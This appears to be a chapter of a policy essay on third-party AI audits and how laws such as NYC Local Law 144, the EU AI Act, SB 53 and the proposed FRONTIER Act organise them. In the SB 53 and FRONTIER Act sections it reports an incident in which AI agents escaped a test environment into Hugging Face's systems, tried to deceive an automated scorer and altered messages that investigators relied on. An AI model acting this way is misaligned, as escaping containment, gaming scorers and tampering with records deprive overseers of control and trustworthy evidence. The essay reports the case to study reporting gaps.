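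### Credibility that an audit hasn't earned

An audit that can detect very little may still impress readers. Suppose one in five claims like the one about monitoring is false. A weak audit approves 95% of true claims but also 70% of false ones. The share of approved claims that are false is then

(0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%.

| What readers know | Chance that the claim is false |
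|---|---|
| No audit took place | 20% |
| A weak audit approved it | 16% |
| A strong audit, which approves only 10% of false claims, approved it | 2.6% |
| At least one of three weak audits approved it | 19.6% |

In the last row, a company hires three weak auditors and publishes only a favourable opinion. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, 97% of false claims will get at least one approval (1 − 0.3³), so readers learn almost nothing from the published opinion. Yet the company can call itself "independently audited" in every case except the first, so a weak audit benefits from the reputation of strong ones.

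Bak-Coleman argues that a standard for independence can have a similar effect. An evaluator with serious conflicts could pass the AEF-1 checklist and look more independent than before. This would do harm if the checklist reassured readers who would otherwise be suspicious. Yet without the standard, readers would lose disclosures such as METR's report that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

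Readers could recognise a weak audit much more easily if every report disclosed:

- how many auditors the company had engaged to examine the claim, and whether any had left or never published
- who chose the scope, what it excluded and why
- what the auditor checked directly and what the company only described
- who could change the report, and what they removed
- who paid, and what ties the auditors had to the company or its competitors over a stated number of years
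- which version of the system the conclusion covers, and when it lapses

The report should also name a lead auditor, who then has a reputation to lose. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results.

These disclosures might show that a clean opinion on the monitoring claim was an AAL-1 opinion about coding agents, based on the company's own description of the monitor, with research agents excluded at the company's request. Most customers would never read that far, but a journalist, an insurer or another evaluator could, and could point out that nobody had checked whether the claim was true of all agents.

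## Laws and institutions that require or supply audits

Companies and evaluators have mostly settled the terms of audits by contract, so a company that dislikes a condition can refuse it. A law can set the terms instead. Whoever writes one has to decide five things:

1. Who appoints the auditor?
2. Who pays?
3. What must the company let the auditor see?
4. Who reads the report?
5. What follows a bad finding?

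A weak answer to one question can undo good answers to the others. If the retailer with the refund chatbot had to hire an auditor but could ignore the result, the audit report would not get its customers their refunds.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped build the software or have a financial interest in either company.

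The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 14% / 20% = 0.70. A federal rule of thumb treats ratios below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.

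In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

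The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the law as an example of rules too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers also have little incentive to comply. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, while publishing a ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit.

The city could have investigated the employers that published nothing, but a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Most applicants don't know that software rejected them, so they have no reason to complain. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Some of those companies may have had a good reason for publishing nothing,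 but the difference suggests that the department's checks weren't thorough.

### The EU AI Act

In the EU, a conformity assessment checks that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), the provider of an AI system that the AI Act classes as high-risk either assesses the system itself or hires a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved.

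Most of the EU AI Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, need only the provider's own assessment. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body unless the provider follows official standards, and AI built into products such as medical devices follows those products' existing rules. Unlike New York, the EU therefore doesn't require an outside auditor for hiring tools. But its requirements cover far more than bias, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security, and national authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

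Notified bodies can also miss violations. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later required unannounced inspections.

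#### Evaluators of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice adds outside evaluators. During its drafting, the think tank interface argued that outside assessment should be the default and that governments should use grants and competitions to increase the supply of assessors.

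The final code makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. A developer may skip it if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from its commitment. The developer appoints and pays the evaluator, and the full report goes to the Commission's AI Office instead of the public. The code also leaves "appropriate" access undefined, a gap that Charnock and colleagues try to fill with their Access Levels. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

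Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models without relying on evaluators that companies choose. It can demand documents, require access through an API or to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are the strongest answer to the five questions in any AI law in force, because the company chooses neither the evaluator nor the consequences, but they will work only if the AI Office can hire people who know what to ask for.

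### Audits under the Digital Services Act

For several years, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or has comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the report, with confidential parts removed, and send the full text to the regulators.

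The independence rules are stricter than the checklist in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. An auditor may not sell the company other services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. But companies still choose their own auditors, and most have chosen large accounting firms.

Besides the audits, the Commission conducts its own investigations. In December 2025, one of them led it to fine the social network X €120 million for breaches that included a misleading verification badge and poor data access for researchers. An audit can help a regulator decide where to look, but a company has more reason to take a negative audit opinion seriously when the regulator can investigate and fine it.

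These audits apply to a chatbot when the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than twice the threshold for designation.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework, describe how they use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an audit, so a developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

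The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but the law counts the loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the attack fell far below that threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

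Another part of the definition comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer. A lawyer could argue that deceiving a scorer still counts, but a reporting rule shouldn't depend on that argument, especially when the developer decides whether to report. In aviation, investigators can learn from near misses before anyone dies, but SB 53 leaves out many of the equivalent cases in AI.

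Illinois will require its largest AI developers to commission third-party audits from 2028. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition credits three states with preparing the way for such audits and compares the auditors' future role to that of accounting firms.

Two bills in California's 2025–26 session dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers have a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June the two sponsors were amending the bills to work together. This makes sense because certification is of little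 use if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and a third-party auditor would check whether each large developer follows its own framework. The bill thus separates two questions that audits often confuse.

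If a developer promises in its framework that monitors will read one in every thousand agent sessions, and they do, a compliance auditor would have to pass it, although a verifier could say that this is far too few. Developers that are large but not very large would get only the compliance audit, so they could pass by following a poor framework perfectly. The bill limits this problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

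The framework would have to cover the company's internal use of models as well as their release. Compliance audits would be annual. Developers would have to publish a short account and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a bill summary from PolicyRisk. An under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds by rule so that the law reaches only developers whose work could be catastrophic.

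The bill would also close much of the gap in SB 53. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, with no requirement that anyone be injured. If OpenAI's research model met the bill's definition of a frontier model, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as one.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill meaningful progress but argues that oversight begins too late if nobody kept records as events happened. An auditor who arrives in December can use logs from March to check whether a monitor was running then, but only if the company kept the logs and nobody could change them. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to alter the messages that investigators later relied on.

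OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its earlier blueprint for a federal law also included third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements depended on steps the blueprint didn't mention. Congress can require audits quickly, but auditors also need agreed tests and criteria, which take longer to develop.

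The bill's prospects are poor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor. President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

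### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump obtained an accord from AI developers instead of a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed four commitments on monitoring, internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

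The accord had no dates until December. After a meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed to these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

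The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company must also hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check, which is an odd order. The auditor could usefully comment on a draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could hire a demanding team for a year and another a friendly consultant for a week, and both would have kept the promise. The gap is real, though Desai has an interest in pointing it out, since her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that required accreditation.

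A public promise can have some legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But Duball reports that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. The accord's main value may be that if one of the six has named no auditor by January, the omission will be easy to notice, and journalists and members of Congress will be able to ask why.

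### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that goes much further than the accord. His proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders, and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The government could stop a training run it considered too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

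According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry controls the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Here the accusation is that a leading company is asking for rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself.

Fixed costs make this plausible. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 0.2% for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic already hosts embedded evaluators, so it would also have less to change than a competitor that has never hosted any.

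Other parts of the plan would hurt the leaders most. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it, and others could catch up in the meantime. A power to block dangerous training would probably affect the largest runs first. Whether the plan protects Anthropic depends on details such as the size threshold and who writes the tests. Sacks would have a strong case if the law covered every developer, or if current leaders designed the tests around their own methods. A law that applied only above a high threshold and funded the audits through a levy on revenue would do much less to keep small companies out.

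The accusation also doesn't show that the risks are imaginary. A company can benefit from a safety rule that the public needs as well.

### Five ways to organise audits

The laws and proposals combine a few basic designs, and two others come from outside AI. The table gives each in its usual form.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Who reads the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
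| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | Whatever the contract allows | The company, then the public in part | The company decides |
| Licensed private verifier | The company, from an approved list | The company | A condition of certification | The licensing agency, and the public in part | The verifier refuses a certificate |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All companies, through a levy | A condition set by law or membership | The fund, a regulator and the public | A regulator acts, if one has the power |
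| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | By agreement or by law | The government first | A regulator acts, if one has the power |
| Incident investigator | The law or the investigator | Taxpayers | Legal power to demand evidence | The public | Recommendations that need an answer |

#### Auditors the company hires

A company that trusts its auditor may disclose more than any law would require, and can start almost immediately. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes outside assessors as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", alongside internal teams. For ordinary systems, commercial audits are already available. Desai reports that an American accountants' association and the company AIUC now offer a security examination together with a certificate for AI agents that includes new tests every quarter. An employer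 or hospital that wants to buy an agent can ask for both.

A company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat did before researchers changed the rules. Buyers may not notice, because they have no easy way to compare auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely improvised, and examines whether to turn it into a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes steps toward doing so, including work on a code of ethics and on the skills auditors need. A professional body could expel dishonest auditors, but it couldn't make companies give honest ones access to their logs.

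#### Licensed private verifiers

Supporters of licensing private verifiers argue that technical rules written into law soon go out of date, whereas verifiers can change their tests whenever the models change. A government would then need only enough expertise to supervise the verifiers. Fathom, which campaigns for this design, hopes that competition between verifiers will produce better tests.

Verifiers may also compete by being lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. American regulators had officially recognised the main agencies, which still gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. A stricter agency could have lost a bank's business to a more lenient one. Licensing verifiers prevents this only if the licensing body repeats some of their work and withdraws licences from those that miss too much.

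Licensing can also create a shortage of auditors. After the PIP fraud, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices and notified bodies. There were then too few notified bodies to process all the applications, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines. The supply of frontier evaluators is much smaller. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI will take about 100 person-weeks to examine one kind of risk. The same work at all six signatories of the accord would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 people for a year, and few organisations could lend that many specialists. If only big accounting firms could afford a licence, the nonprofits with the most experience of frontier models might have to work for them or stop evaluating.

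#### A pooled fund that assigns auditors

A fund that collects money from every company and assigns the auditors would remove the simplest reason for auditors to be lenient, since no company could punish a harsh auditor by hiring another. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators and protect their independence. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would be easier on small developers than a fixed fee. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with $50 billion would pay $5 million a year and one with $500 million would pay $50,000.

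Someone still has to control the fund. Some American proposals take FINRA as their model, a private body that oversees stockbrokers and is funded by them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that such industry funding raises questions about incentives and conflicts of interest. It also asks whether a new body would be guaranteed access to models or whether the laboratories would decide. If membership is voluntary, five or six companies could provide nearly all the money, and one that disliked a report could leave. A compulsory levy avoids this but needs a law.

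Companies that profit from choosing their own examiners will probably oppose a law that assigns examiners to them. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into practice. Assignment also works badly when there are only two or three qualified evaluators, because a company can guess which one it will get.

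#### Government testing institutes

A government institute doesn't need clients, and its staff can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that private auditors may not see. The British and American institutes have found safety problems in unreleased systems, which developers then fixed. But an institute can lose its staff, budget or freedom to publish when the government's priorities change.

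The US government's AI testing agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, and officials there have since been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

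According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, some critics worry that the findings could now be changed or muted to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and didn't release it. Outsiders can't judge the framework without reading it.

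A law requiring the centre to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would help, as would a rule that the president can't dismiss its director without stating a reason. Neither would give the centre a right to access models, which it can still do only by agreement. The EU's AI Office has that legal right, but it is part of the Commission, which also sets Europe's industrial policy and may sometimes be reluctant to confront a company it hopes will invest.

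#### A standing incident investigator

The strongest argument for a permanent investigator is that it could have examined the questions OpenAI left out of the Hugging Face investigation, such as why its safeguards failed. It would also need far fewer specialists than annual audits, since most companies would have no serious incident in a given year. Regular auditors could learn from its reports which faults to look for.

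The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, began work in 2022. Although it had no power to demand evidence, in 2024 it published a report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone networks. The board had shown that a small body can openly criticise a very large company, but it had no statutory protection because it was created by executive order.

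An investigator also starts work only after the damage is done. That is tolerable when a refund tool fails, but not when an incident kills thousands of people. Under a definition of incidents as narrow as SB 53's, an investigator might never have been officially notified of the Hugging Face incident.

### Which harms the rules leave out

All five designs could work as intended and still miss what matters to most people. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a bad assessment system could overlook the most important ways harm happens, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

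New York's audits measure selection rates by sex and ethnicity but not by age or disability, so an audit could find equal rates even if a video interview tool gave low scores to people with a speech impairment. For frontier AI, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophic risk, so an auditor could confirm full compliance without reading any ordinary conversations. The audit would not cover a chatbot that wrongly refused refunds, or one whose flattery led to a user's breakdown, unless another law required it. The Digital Services Act is broader because it also requires the largest services to assess risks to health, children and fundamental rights, but services below its size threshold are exempt from this requirement.

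Assessors also need to know what to look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that people still disagree about the main risks and that it is hard to predict how a system will be used. A fixed list of tests would at least be clear, but companies would tune their systems to it. An auditor free to investigate complaints from the public could find harms missing from the list.

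The risk that an audit will shield a company is greatest when the certificate has legal value. Under the original SB 813, a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence after someone was hurt. This was meant to give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but if the certifier had been careless, the injured person might have been worse off than with no audit. A narrower defence could apply only to risks that the certifier tested, and only if the developer had shown the certifier everything it knew about them.
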